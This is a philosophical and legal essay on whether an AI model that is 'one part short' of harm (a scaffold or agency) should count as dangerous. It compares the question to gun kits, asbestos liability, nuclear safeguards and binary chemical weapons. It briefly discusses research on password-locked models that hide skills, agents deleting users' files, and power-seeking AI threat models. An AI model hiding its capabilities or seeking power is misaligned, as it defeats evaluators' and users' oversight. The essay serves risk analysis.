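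Aristotle puts things that would become something else by themselves, if nothing stopped them, in a separate category. Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research account for such AI systems by dividing capabilities into three sets. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now with the access it has. Absolute capabilities are what it could do given any possible access. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus anything the system could do with access it could get for itself. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

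Premise (3) covers only contextual capabilities, so it makes no distinction between a planner that could rent its own server and one that must wait for somebody to connect it. Even the reachable set leaves out what other people choose to give the system, which is how systems get most of their scaffolds. Sharkey and colleagues address this separately by recommending that auditors review any decision to widen a system's access.

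Modern philosophers of action distinguish general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with two trained tennis players. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the one standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability, because the other is miles from any court and has no racquet. The entry reserves the word "ability" for agents, but the comparison works loosely for objects too. An unloaded gun is like the player without a racquet, while uranium ore is more like somebody who has never played. The chess engine is like somebody who is very good at a different game. The planning model has the general ability to plan a coup but no specific ability to carry one out.

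In these terms, premise (3) amounts to the claim that only specific abilities are dangerous. But we would still consider an expert safe-breaker dangerous if the tools were at home. The distinction does, however, reflect the fact that lacking equipment is different from lacking skill, and the objector is often right that skill is harder to supply.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model's latent capabilities, which a prompt or a direct adjustment to the model's internal activity can draw out, from absent ones, which need training. But the kind of change a model needs doesn't reliably indicate how much work the change takes. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations often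 fully restored the skill.

Jennifer McKitrick took a third approach in 2003, arguing that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that whether a thing has them depends partly on its surroundings. For example, when a homeowner changes the front door lock, the old key loses the power to open the door, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Park (2017) disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defending the view that an object's dispositions don't depend on its surroundings, partly because it seems that an object would keep them in a world that contained nothing else. Someone on Park's side could reply that the key can still open any lock of the right shape, but the front door no longer has one.

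Which side is right hardly matters for judging danger, because both agree that the key opened the door yesterday and won't today. How dangerous something is depends on its surroundings in the same way. An antique pistol is less of a threat if nobody makes its cartridges any more. A planner that prints DNA sequences is much more dangerous where many laboratories make DNA to order than where none do, because without them it produces only text. The chess engine is the exception, since it is hard to think of surroundings in which its skill at chess would hurt anyone.

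A model can therefore become more dangerous even if its file doesn't change. Similarly, the safety engineer Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents in industrial plants usually follow a change in either the system or the environment where it operates. A developer who truthfully reports at release that a model lacks X has to check again later, even if nobody has changed the model.

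Philosophers also distinguish a missing part from a safeguard. *Unfinkable dispositions* discusses a poison taken by someone who has the antidote ready. The antidote interrupts the process by which the poison kills but doesn't change the poison itself, and we still call it poisonous. A chatbot trained to refuse is like the poison with an antidote at hand. The unloaded gun is different because it is missing a part, and no safeguard is holding it back.

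David Lewis described a stranger case in *Finkish Dispositions*. A thing has no disposition to respond to some stimulus, yet it would respond, because it would gain the disposition as soon as the stimulus arrived. Veedrac's imaginary text model, which suggests the script that would let it act, comes close to this. The model has no tendency to act in the world until somebody makes an ambitious request, which is when people would want to rely on it having none.

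### If everything is one part away

A good objection is that if potential counts, everything is dangerous. A spreadsheet could do harm if combined with a superhuman planner, a chess engine if connected to a missile launcher, and uranium ore if combined with the other parts of a bomb. Since "one part away from harm" describes all of them, it can't be a reason to worry about any of them in particular.

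The number of missing parts can't show that the planning model is nearer to being dangerous than the ore, because that number depends on how somebody describes the parts. "A weapons programme" can count as one part, and a 30-line loop can count as 30. Where the base system ends is also partly a matter of choice. The *STPA Handbook* describes a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its scaffold as largely conventional. They suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed every time people evaluate it. By that convention, a company that always tests its planner inside a loop has an agent, while a company that tests the identical file without a loop has a planner that is one part short, even though the two files are equally dangerous.

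A better reply starts with what the base system contributes. Harding and Sharadin reject as too weak the proposal that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under any conditions. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done the arithmetic, because the user supplied the result. Many of the objector's examples have the same flaw, because the danger comes from the added part and not the base system. The missile launcher would be just as deadly if a coin toss controlled it instead of a chess engine, and the superhuman planner would be just as much of a threat without the spreadsheet.

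This suggests checking whether the harm is still possible when the base system is swapped for something trivial and the added part is kept. If it is, the base system wasn't contributing to the harm. Tallinn's loop sends out junk when it is connected to a poor planner, so the good planner was contributing. This check excludes most of the "everything" in the objection, but it doesn't exclude ore, since nobody can make a uranium bomb without uranium. If we aren't afraid of ore, it must be because ore is very far from being a bomb and was never the hard part of making one.

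Researchers can run a related check on real models by supplying what a model seems to lack and measuring the difference. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that work with images as well as text. It breaks a task into steps, where some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and defines capability on a step as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

Here X = 1 means that the model gets the step right, and do(A = a) means that the experimenter puts the earlier results into state a. The score is the model's natural capability when the experimenter supplies no earlier results, its intrinsic capability when the experimenter supplies correct ones, and its resilience capability when the experimenter supplies wrong ones.

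The same design would suit a planner that loses track of long tasks. Suppose it finishes 3% of them unaided and 80% when the experimenter supplies an accurate record of what it has done so far. Then the missing part was the record. If the score rises only to 6%, the planner lacks something else as well, and adding memory alone would not be enough. The third condition, in which the record is faulty, tests how good a scaffold the planner needs. A planner that copes with a faulty record can work with a crude scaffold, but one that fails needs a good scaffold, which fewer people can build.

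### Measuring the distance

Once we know that the base system contributes something, we can ask how near it is to harm without counting parts. How much would the missing part cost, and how long would it take to add? How much skill would that require? Can people buy the part, or must they invent it? How many people could do all this? Was the base system or the part harder to get? Rough answers for the four examples are below. The planning model is imaginary. It can recover when a step goes wrong, and its developer has published the weights.

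| | Unloaded gun | Uranium ore | Chess engine | Planning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part | Cartridges | Enrichment and a weapons programme | Almost every skill except chess | A scaffold |
| Time to add it | Seconds | Years | As long as building a different AI | An afternoon |
| Skill needed | Very little | Large teams of specialists | That of AI researchers, who would start afresh | That of a competent programmer |
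| Who could do it | Anyone with the right cartridges | Some governments | Nobody, in any useful sense | A great many people |
| Harder to get | Varies from country to country | The missing part | The missing part | The model |

The ore and the planning model are each "one part away", but they are opposites in how easily they could be made dangerous. Firearms laws make a rougher version of this comparison when they cover objects that somebody could "readily" convert into a weapon.

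The hardest requirement tends to determine how near a system is to being dangerous, so we shouldn't average the requirements. A part that costs £20 is not close at hand if only 40 people in the world know how to fit it. We should therefore count only the people who meet every requirement. Suppose a million people could write the loop for a planner, but only the 300 employees of one company have access to the planner. At most 300 people can combine the two. If the company publishes the weights, that number rises to nearly a million, although the loop is no easier to write. We therefore learn little from a statement such as "the scaffold is trivial" by itself.

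The distance also depends on who is trying. A government laboratory may be a week away from something that a lone amateur will never manage. The distance can shrink even while nobody is working on the base system, because parts get cheaper and people publish instructions. A figure for how close a model is to some harm therefore needs a date and a description of who is assumed to be trying.

The last row of the table matters most for deciding what to guard. Ore is common and enrichment plants are rare, so it makes sense to watch the plants. With the planning model it is the other way round, since loops are everywhere and only one planner of that quality exists. The objector's usual advice, to worry about the missing part when it turns up, is right for ore and bad for the planner. It would be better advice if comparable planners were already available from ten other places, because then guarding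 this one would achieve little. (Policy writers discuss that comparison under the name of marginal risk.)

### One per cent a year

The number of people who could add the part has a larger effect than most of us would guess. Suppose that N actors, who may be people or organisations, could each add it, and that each does so at a rate of r per year. The chance that any one of them has still not done it after T years is exp(−rT), the same formula that gives the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed. If the actors decide independently, we multiply N of these chances together to find the chance that nobody has done it, which is exp(−NrT). The chance that at least one of them has added the part is therefore

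1 − exp(−NrT).

If r = 1% and T = 5 years, the chance is about 5% with one actor, 39% with ten, and 99% with a hundred. At the same r, the chance reaches 50% after about 69 years with one actor and a little over eight months with a hundred.

Each of those hundred actors could truthfully report a 95% chance of leaving the part out for the whole five years, and someone who interviewed them one at a time would be wrongly reassured. This mistake is common in the control reading of the objection. Karnofsky's remark about what would tempt a reasonable person described a typical actor, but the result depends on the sum over all of them. If the actors differ, we can replace Nr with the sum of their individual rates, so one enthusiast with a rate of 1 per year counts as much as a hundred reluctant people at 1%.

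The weak point is the assumption that the actors' chances are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the part can work at all. If it can, each actor adds it at a rate of 2% a year, and if it can't, nobody ever will. Each actor's average rate is still 1% a year, and the five-year chance for a single actor is still about 5%. But the chance that at least one of a hundred actors adds it falls from 99% to 50%, because half the time all hundred fail for the same reason. Other shared obstacles have the same effect, such as needing a chip that only one firm makes or depending on a company that can cut off everyone's access to the model at once.

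Shared causes of failure are usually a problem for engineers. Leveson lists common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components at once, among the things that defeat backup systems. A shared cause also makes joint failure more likely here, but that helps, because we want every attempt to fail. The objector could therefore argue that the same obstacle stops everyone, which may be a strong defence even when there are many actors. The claim that nobody will bother is weak in that case.

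Shared causes can also raise the rate, r, for all the actors at once, for example if the part gets cheaper or somebody publishes a recipe. If a single actor's rate starts at 1% a year and doubles each year, the chance over five years is about 27%, where a constant rate gave 5%. Copying also keeps real actors from being independent. It doesn't affect this calculation, because there is nobody to copy until the first actor adds the part, but it does affect how many others follow.

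The formula also gives only the chance that somebody adds the part, and most people who put a loop around a planner do so for harmless purposes, such as booking holidays. To estimate the chance of harm, r should include only the additions that would lead to it. If one addition in a thousand would, r falls to 0.001% a year, and a hundred actors over five years produce a chance of about 0.5%. A million actors still make it practically certain. Nobody has good measurements of r for most harms, so these results are only as good as the guesses that go into them. But if two people disagree about whether a missing part makes a system safe, they can at least use the formula to find out whether they disagree about N, r, or what the actors have in common.

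### Whether the harm belongs to the added part

Someone might accept that the missing part will certainly arrive and still insist that the part, not the base system, is responsible for the harm, because the harm began only after the part was added.

John Stuart Mill thought that the cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it. *Nancy Leveson Hazard Analysis*, a post on the maritime forum gCaptain, quotes Mill's definition and applies it to fire, which needs something flammable, a source of ignition, and oxygen. Anyone who calls only the match the cause is taking the other two for granted. Lewis, crediting the philosopher C. B. Martin, made a similar point in *Finkish Dispositions*, that two things are sometimes each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly.

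The objector's inference goes wrong because the objector considers only what happens when we remove the loop. Let the harm count as 1. The planner and the loop each produce 0 alone, and together they produce 1. Removing the loop reduces the harm from 1 to 0, but so does removing the planner, so each makes the whole difference given the other. If we treated these differences as shares of the harm, they would add up to 2, twice the harm that occurred.

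Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result, called the Shapley value. It credits each part with the change it makes on arrival, averaged over every order in which the parts could arrive. With a planner and a loop, whichever comes second gets all the credit, so each receives half on average. The claim that the harm belongs to the added part looks convincing only because we picture the planner coming first. Today the order is often reversed, because people already have ready-made scaffolds on their computers when a company releases a new model.

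The split is equal only when there is one of each. With one planner and nine interchangeable loops, the planner makes the difference unless it arrives first of the ten, so its share is nine-tenths and each loop gets about 1%. With nine planners and one loop, the shares are reversed. The Shapley value thus gives more to the scarcer part, as the last row of the table did. It gives most of the responsibility for a uranium bomb to the enrichment plant when many mines could have supplied the ore, which fits the common view that ore is not the problem. It gives the spreadsheet nothing, because the superhuman planner could do the damage without it.

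Counting parts is a problem here too, because the shares depend on how the system is divided. If the planner is described as two necessary parts, a model of the world and a way of searching for plans, the harm is split three ways and the planner's share rises from half to two-thirds, even though the planner itself hasn't changed. The calculation can refute the claim that the added part must be responsible for all of the harm, but a court that used it to set damages would have to decide how many parts a planner has.

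Blame is a separate matter. If someone connects a planner to a DNA laboratory to kill people, that person is more to blame than the programmer who wrote the planner. If the programmer published it after colleagues had warned that somebody would do this, the programmer is also partly to blame, and the murderer's greater blame doesn't reduce the programmer's.

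## How law and arms control treat things one part short of a weapon

Legislators and judges have often had to decide how to treat something that lacks only its last part, usually because somebody selling or storing it said that it didn't count yet. They have done so for gun kits, ships' machinery sold without its asbestos insulation, nuclear material, and chemical weapons stored as separate ingredients. In each case, contrary to premise (3), they counted some things that could not do harm as they stood. But they disagreed a good deal about how far from harm a thing can be and still count.

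### Gun kits

Under US law, a gun does not have to work to count as a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as any weapon, "including a starter gun", that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when it is sold separately. Firearms dealers need a federal licence and must run background checks and keep sales records, and manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies argued that a kit of parts is not a firearm and sold kits without meeting these requirements. Police forces and other agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 home-made guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

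The agency that enforces the Act, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), responded in 2022 with a rule that extended the definition to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily complete. Gun makers and hobbyists sued, and the lower courts agreed with them that the Act covers no kit, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

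Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, focused mainly on one product, a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. To judge how much work "readily" allows, Gorsuch used the statute's example of a starter gun. Congress called it a firearm even though it fires blanks, and somebody with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour. Gorsuch reasoned that the kit must also qualify, because completing it takes no more time, skill or equipment.

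Gorsuch also had to show that the kit was already a "weapon". He relied on how people talk about man-made things. A novelist may ask a friend to read her new novel when it is still an unfinished manuscript, and someone back from IKEA may say he bought a table when he bought a box of parts. He admitted that this usage has limits, since a few lines are not a novel and a pile of logs is not a table. He compared the difficulty to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as one removes grains, and he didn't say where the line was for gun kits. The challengers had claimed that no kit could ever qualify, so one clear example was enough to defeat them.

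ATF's test for "readily" has eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, the availability of other parts, the scope of the work, and whether it is feasible. These are very close to the measures of distance to harm. Small Arms Review, a trade magazine, printed the definition as ATF first proposed it, in which a process need only be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" and no single factor controls the result. The list has no weights or threshold, so two officials could agree on every fact about a kit and still classify it differently.

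Justice Clarence Thomas objected to this approach in his dissent. He wrote that a kit is no more a weapon than the unformed block of metal that ATF's rule exempts. He also worried about the AR-15, the most popular semi-automatic rifle in America, which owners can convert into a machine gun with cheap pieces of metal. If an object counts as whatever it can be converted into, then millions of people own illegal machine guns. The majority answered that a different statute, with different wording, covers machine guns, and that the government had disclaimed any such reading. Thomas still complained that the majority's method "offers no limiting principle".

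This is the objection that everything is one part away from harm, applied by a judge to an actual rifle. I think the majority had a better answer in the starter gun than in its argument about wording. The starter gun sets a rough limit of about an hour's work by an untrained person, though an AR-15 owner could argue about which side of it the rifle falls on. But the Court had that limit only because Congress happened to name the starter gun as an example in 1968. Anyone who writes a similar rule for AI systems will need an equivalent, an agreed example of a system that is just near enough to doing harm to count.

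Thomas's other objection is harder to dismiss. ATF's rule lets officials consider the tools, instructions and marketing that a seller supplies with an unfinished part. He reproduced photographs of two unfinished receivers that lacked the same machining. ATF regulates the one that comes with drill bits and a jig, which is a guide for drilling in the right place, but not the other. Thomas could not see how a separate object can change what a piece of metal is. He seems to be right about that, but the jig plainly affects how soon a buyer could be shooting with it. The majority left the issue for another case. It would arise immediately with open weights, since a developer can publish the same file with or without a ready-made scaffold.

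Some of the other justices were uneasy about the line. Justice Samuel Alito, the other dissenter, agreed that the statute covers a kit that is nearly assembled, and objected mainly that the majority asked only whether the rule had any valid use. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the line "is not entirely clear", although people who cross it can go to prison. He was partly reassured that, for most of these offences, prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a manufacturer in doubt can send the product to ATF and ask.

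In August 2026, however, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the definitions in the ATF rule are unconstitutionally vague because they never establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), he also found a violation of the right to bear arms. His order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It is not clear that the word "readily" makes the definitions vague. ATF (2024) has pointed out that the federal definition of a machine gun also contains the word, and that courts have repeatedly upheld that definition against vagueness challenges, in one case as early as 1973.

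Treating a nearly finished weapon as a weapon can also protect it from regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun' Ban* reports that Judge Maryellen Noreika struck down Delaware's ban on unfinished frames the following month. She reasoned that they are not functionally different from firearms and so have the same constitutional protection. A similar premise had supported regulation in the Supreme Court. Delaware has asked her to reconsider.

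### Machinery sold without its asbestos

The gun cases are about what a seller must do before anyone is hurt, while courts in product liability cases decide who pays afterwards. In one such case, the Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the defendants made the missing-part objection almost word for word.

Five companies made pumps, blowers, turbines and similar equipment for US Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it without the asbestos, which the Navy added later. The industry calls equipment delivered this way "bare metal". Two sailors who had worked on the ships, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer and died. Their families argued that the companies should have warned the crews, who could then have worn masks. The firms that made the asbestos had gone bankrupt,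 and the families believed they could not sue the Navy. The equipment makers replied that the danger came from a part they had neither made nor sold.

The justices rejected that defence by six votes to three. They also rejected the lower court's rule, under which a manufacturer may be liable for any dangerous addition that it could have foreseen. Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, thought this rule was much too broad. People can foreseeably use most products with many others, so a company that had to imagine and warn about every combination would face a heavy burden and give its customers too many warnings. Under the ISO/IEC safety guide, designers should consider foreseeable misuse, but the justices were unwilling to make companies pay damages just because a danger was foreseeable.

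The Court settled on a test with three conditions, all of which must hold before a manufacturer has a duty to warn:

- its product requires the part;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses;
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, or if the product would be useless without it. A product also requires a part if the manufacturer installs it knowing that the part will wear out and need a similar replacement.

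Kavanaugh's main reason was that the company that makes a turbine knows what the finished machine will be like, while a company that makes insulation may know only that its product could be used in many machines. The maker of the base system is therefore often better placed to see the danger than whoever supplies the last part. People who say that worry should start with the missing part tend to assume the opposite. The duty also added little burden, because these companies already had to print warnings about their own products.

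Gorsuch, who later wrote the gun-kit opinion, dissented here, along with Thomas and Alito. He argued that under the traditional rule, a company has to warn only about its own product. The maker of the dangerous part can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, he said, and has less reason to do so if other companies share the liability. He added that customers expect the traditional rule. A cook who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives and would be surprised to find one about undercooked meat. He asked whether companies that sell hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat if the new standard spread.

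He also doubted that anyone could apply the test. Does a turbine require asbestos if another insulator would work less well or cost more? If the turbine and its insulation are one product, why isn't the whole ship one product, so that the propeller's manufacturer must warn about asbestos around the turbine? Harding and Sharadin found the same problem in separating a model from its scaffold. And he thought it unfair to hold companies to a duty they could not have known about when they sold the equipment decades earlier.

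The DeVries test would excuse AI developers in most of the cases that worry people. A language model requires a program that turns its scores into words, but it doesn't require a loop that uses it to plan coups, and planning coups is not among its intended uses. A user who wants to do harm also already knows the danger, so a warning would be pointless. The test fits accidents better. Suppose a company sells a model for running agents and has reason to know that such agents sometimes delete their users' files. It could hardly excuse itself by arguing that the customer's scaffold deleted them. American courts need not follow DeVries outside maritime cases, however, because the justices limited their rule to maritime law, which has long shown special concern for sailors.

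### Nuclear material, measured in days

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. It is the only one of these authorities that gives a number for how far something is from being a weapon. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb.

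When the agency estimates this time, it assumes that the state has everything else it needs for a bomb. It supposes that the state has already built all the necessary factories, tested the processes on harmless substitutes, and finished and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. This is a sensible precaution, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but are unlikely to find drawings kept in a safe. The agency then uses these times to decide how quickly it should aim to notice that material has gone.

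| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency's standard agreement exempts mining and ore processing from these routine checks. Uranium ore and plutonium metal are both "potential" bombs in a loose sense, but the agency treats each according to how close it is to being a bomb.

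The weakness is in the top row. If inspectors come every 30 days and a state needs ten days to convert its metal, a state that starts on a random day has a two-in-three chance of finishing before they return, and one that starts the morning after they leave is sure to finish. The physicist Thomas Cochran made this kind of criticism in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2008). The goals are a compromise between the physics and what inspectors can manage. The agency also adjusts the schedule partly by who holds the material, allowing longer intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

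### Chemical weapons in two halves

A binary chemical weapon keeps its ingredients apart until somebody uses it, so its owner could truthfully say that the stockpile contains no poison gas. The definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, rule out that defence. Under Article II, chemical weapons are toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients), munitions designed to release them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions, "together or separately". An ingredient in a barrel or an empty shell can therefore be a chemical weapon.

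The Convention also singles out one ingredient as the "key component", the precursor that plays the "most important role in determining the toxic properties of the final product" and reacts rapidly with the others. When a country has to destroy its stocks on a schedule, a quantity of key component counts as all the finished agent it could yield if nothing were wasted, even though it has not yet been mixed with the other component. The country must also destroy a matching quantity of that other component.

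When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients that it had stored unmixed. If only finished weapons counted, its arsenal would have been rather small.

Without an exemption, the definition would outlaw much of the chemical industry, because many precursors have ordinary uses. It therefore exempts chemicals that their owner intends for permitted purposes, as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. This means the same drum of chemicals can count as a weapon or a raw material, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Intentions are hard to inspect, so the quantity has to serve as evidence of them. A small factory that stores enough for a war would be suspicious. Inspectors can also count only what they find, and in the years after 2013 they kept reporting gaps in what Syria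 had declared.

### The countries that stopped one step short

So far these regimes mostly support the view that potential counts. The best evidence against it comes from the history of nuclear weapons. The hardest part of building a bomb is making the fissile material, either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists 31 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2012. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The other 21 had at least some ability to make the material and never produced a bomb.

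Japan is the clearest case of a country a short step from having a nuclear weapon. It started extracting plutonium at Tokai in 1977, and at the end of 2023 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. The IAEA estimates that a country might make one bomb from roughly 8 kilograms, so Japan had enough for about a thousand. It has been in something like this position for decades, with skilled engineers, plenty of money and a nuclear-armed neighbour, North Korea, that has fired missiles over it. Japan still has not built a bomb, which shows that people don't always take the last step, even when it is short.

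Not all of the 21 were so close. The dataset includes laboratory-scale plants, and a country with one of those may have been many years from a weapon. Some of the others tried to go further, and other governments stopped them. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the United States pressed Taiwan to end its programme in the 1980s, and Libya gave up its own in 2003 after long negotiations. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, although Iran had no bomb. Countries did not take the last step partly because other governments acted before they could. Those governments monitored the material and sometimes used force against countries that were only close to a weapon, which is roughly the opposite of waiting to worry until the missing part appears.

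"Few have built bombs" also understates the record, since ten of the 31 countries that could make the material went on to build the weapon. Nobody would be reassured if a similar share of the people who could put a scaffold around a dangerous planner used it to attack somebody. But most of the ten wanted a bomb before they had the plants, and built the plants to get one. Among countries that wanted only electricity, the rate may be close to zero, which supports Karnofsky's view of what tempts a reasonable person.

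When there are many actors, even a small difference in the rate at which they complete a weapon matters a lot. Suppose that the 21 countries spent an average of 25 years each within reach of a bomb, or 525 country-years in all. If each had a 0.2% chance of building one each year, there would still be about a 35% chance that none did (exp(−1.05) ≈ 0.35). The record is therefore weak evidence that the rate is zero rather than 0.2%. It is also biased in the objector's favor, because these are by definition the countries that held back. The difference between the two rates hardly matters for 21 countries, but if 100,000 people could each add the missing part to an AI system, a rate of 0.2% would mean about 200 cases a year.

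### What carries over to software

The nuclear regime works because of a physical bottleneck. Many people understand roughly how a bomb works, but very few can get the material, and the plants that make it are large and expensive. Training a leading AI model looks somewhat similar, since it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and few organisations can afford it. The resemblance mostly ends after training, when the product is a file. Running a large model still takes powerful hardware, but anyone with a credit card can rent some.

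The accounting that the other regimes depend on doesn't work for things that can be copied. Inspectors who weigh a stock of plutonium can notice that 8 kilograms have been stolen, but a developer whose model weights are copied still has all of them. A serial number helps police trace a pistol because it identifies a single object. A developer who withdraws a published model can delete only its own copies, whereas physical weapons can be dismantled or removed. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart, and inspectors watched ships carry off the chemicals that Syria had declared.

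Inspection also depends on how long the missing step takes. The IAEA can work with monthly or yearly goals because converting nuclear material for use in a weapon takes at least days and often months. If a programmer can add a scaffold to a model in an afternoon, inspectors would have to visit more than once a day, which nobody could organise for people's homes. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check every request as it arrives, which makes a hosted model easier to monitor than plutonium in this respect.

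The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose applies only in part to AI models. A regulator can ask what a developer intends, and the size of a chemical stockpile may also reveal its owner's purpose. There is no similar evidence in the number of copies of a model, because a single copy is enough to help both a student with homework and an attacker.

Gun kits are probably the closest match to an AI system that is one part short of being able to do harm. The last step is cheap, and many people can take it, most of them hobbyists who mean no harm. The 2022 rule on kits also shares a difficulty with AI statutes that cover modified models, which is deciding how much work must remain before something is no longer covered. But the rule applies at the point of sale, where a business can check each buyer, while someone who publishes open weights uploads them once and may never learn who downloaded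 them. Guns are moving toward this kind of online distribution too. According to TechSpot, a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department allowed Defense Distributed to put its gun blueprints online, but a federal judge declared the settlement illegal the following year.

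## Who adds the missing part, and how often it has happened

The control reading of the missing-part objection predicts that nobody who has the system can get the missing part, or that nobody will bother to add it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, this has to be true of everyone who downloads them, and the developer can't tell who that will be. The developer, a rival company, a customer, a criminal or a thief can prove the prediction wrong by adding the part, and lately so can the AI system itself.

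### Developers and rivals

A system's developer knows it best and often has the most to gain from giving it agency, though people who say that a system lacks agency tend to picture an outsider adding it later. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gave a commercial reason for developers to add it. A tool needs a person to approve and carry out its suggestions, and people are slow. Gwern cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps come to take most of the time.

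Suppose a model takes 50 minutes to write a change to a program, and a programmer takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves a sixth of the time. If a later model writes the same change in 30 seconds, dropping the check makes the process 21 times faster. People therefore have more reason to drop the check as models get faster, even though the check takes no longer than before.

The person may also stop contributing much. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes a misclick. Chess has clear results, so everyone could see when the human had become a liability. This is harder to see in most jobs, and a company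 may drop the human check too early.

Gwern also thought that agents would learn better than tools. A system that can choose its own data, decide how long to work on a problem and experiment should learn more than one that takes its data as given, as Karnofsky's tool did. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were in none of the human games. Gwern added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Gwern granted that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

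Language models have developed in roughly the same order as AlphaGo. Their biggest early gains came from predicting a fixed body of text, which is about the most tool-like way to learn. Gwern's argument gave no reason to expect those gains. Since about 2024, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning, rewarding models for solving problems and finishing tasks.

This kind of part can be hard to see from outside. Gwern mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, but viewers saw a list of videos both before and after the change.

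Competition makes it harder for a developer to hold back. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, companies are making their AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. *LLMs as a planning overhang* offers a simpler reason, that machine learning researchers love making things. It therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on planners, so that agents arrive before much unused planning ability has built up for them to use. This makes sense if the overhang is the main danger. Armies also face pressure from rivals. Gwern points out that the Pentagon insisted it would always keep a person in the decision to fire, but that by 2019 its papers had begun to discuss weapons whose actions people would only audit afterwards.

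*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for those plans. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if so, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, which makes the chance of both 52%.

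Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, that counts as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. So the 80% covers agents that people want, agents that are the cheapest way to get something else, and agency that develops as a by-product of training. Carlsmith relied mostly on the usefulness of agents, and would have been substantially reassured to learn that systems that aren't agents could do the same jobs.

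The remaining 20% came mainly from the possibility that they can. Carlsmith thought people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a human task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of the world that driving might seem to require. A collection of specialised systems might therefore do work that seems to call for an agent. But Carlsmith also described how such a collection could run a company. One system predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Each supplies what the others are missing, so together they run the company even though none of them has that goal.

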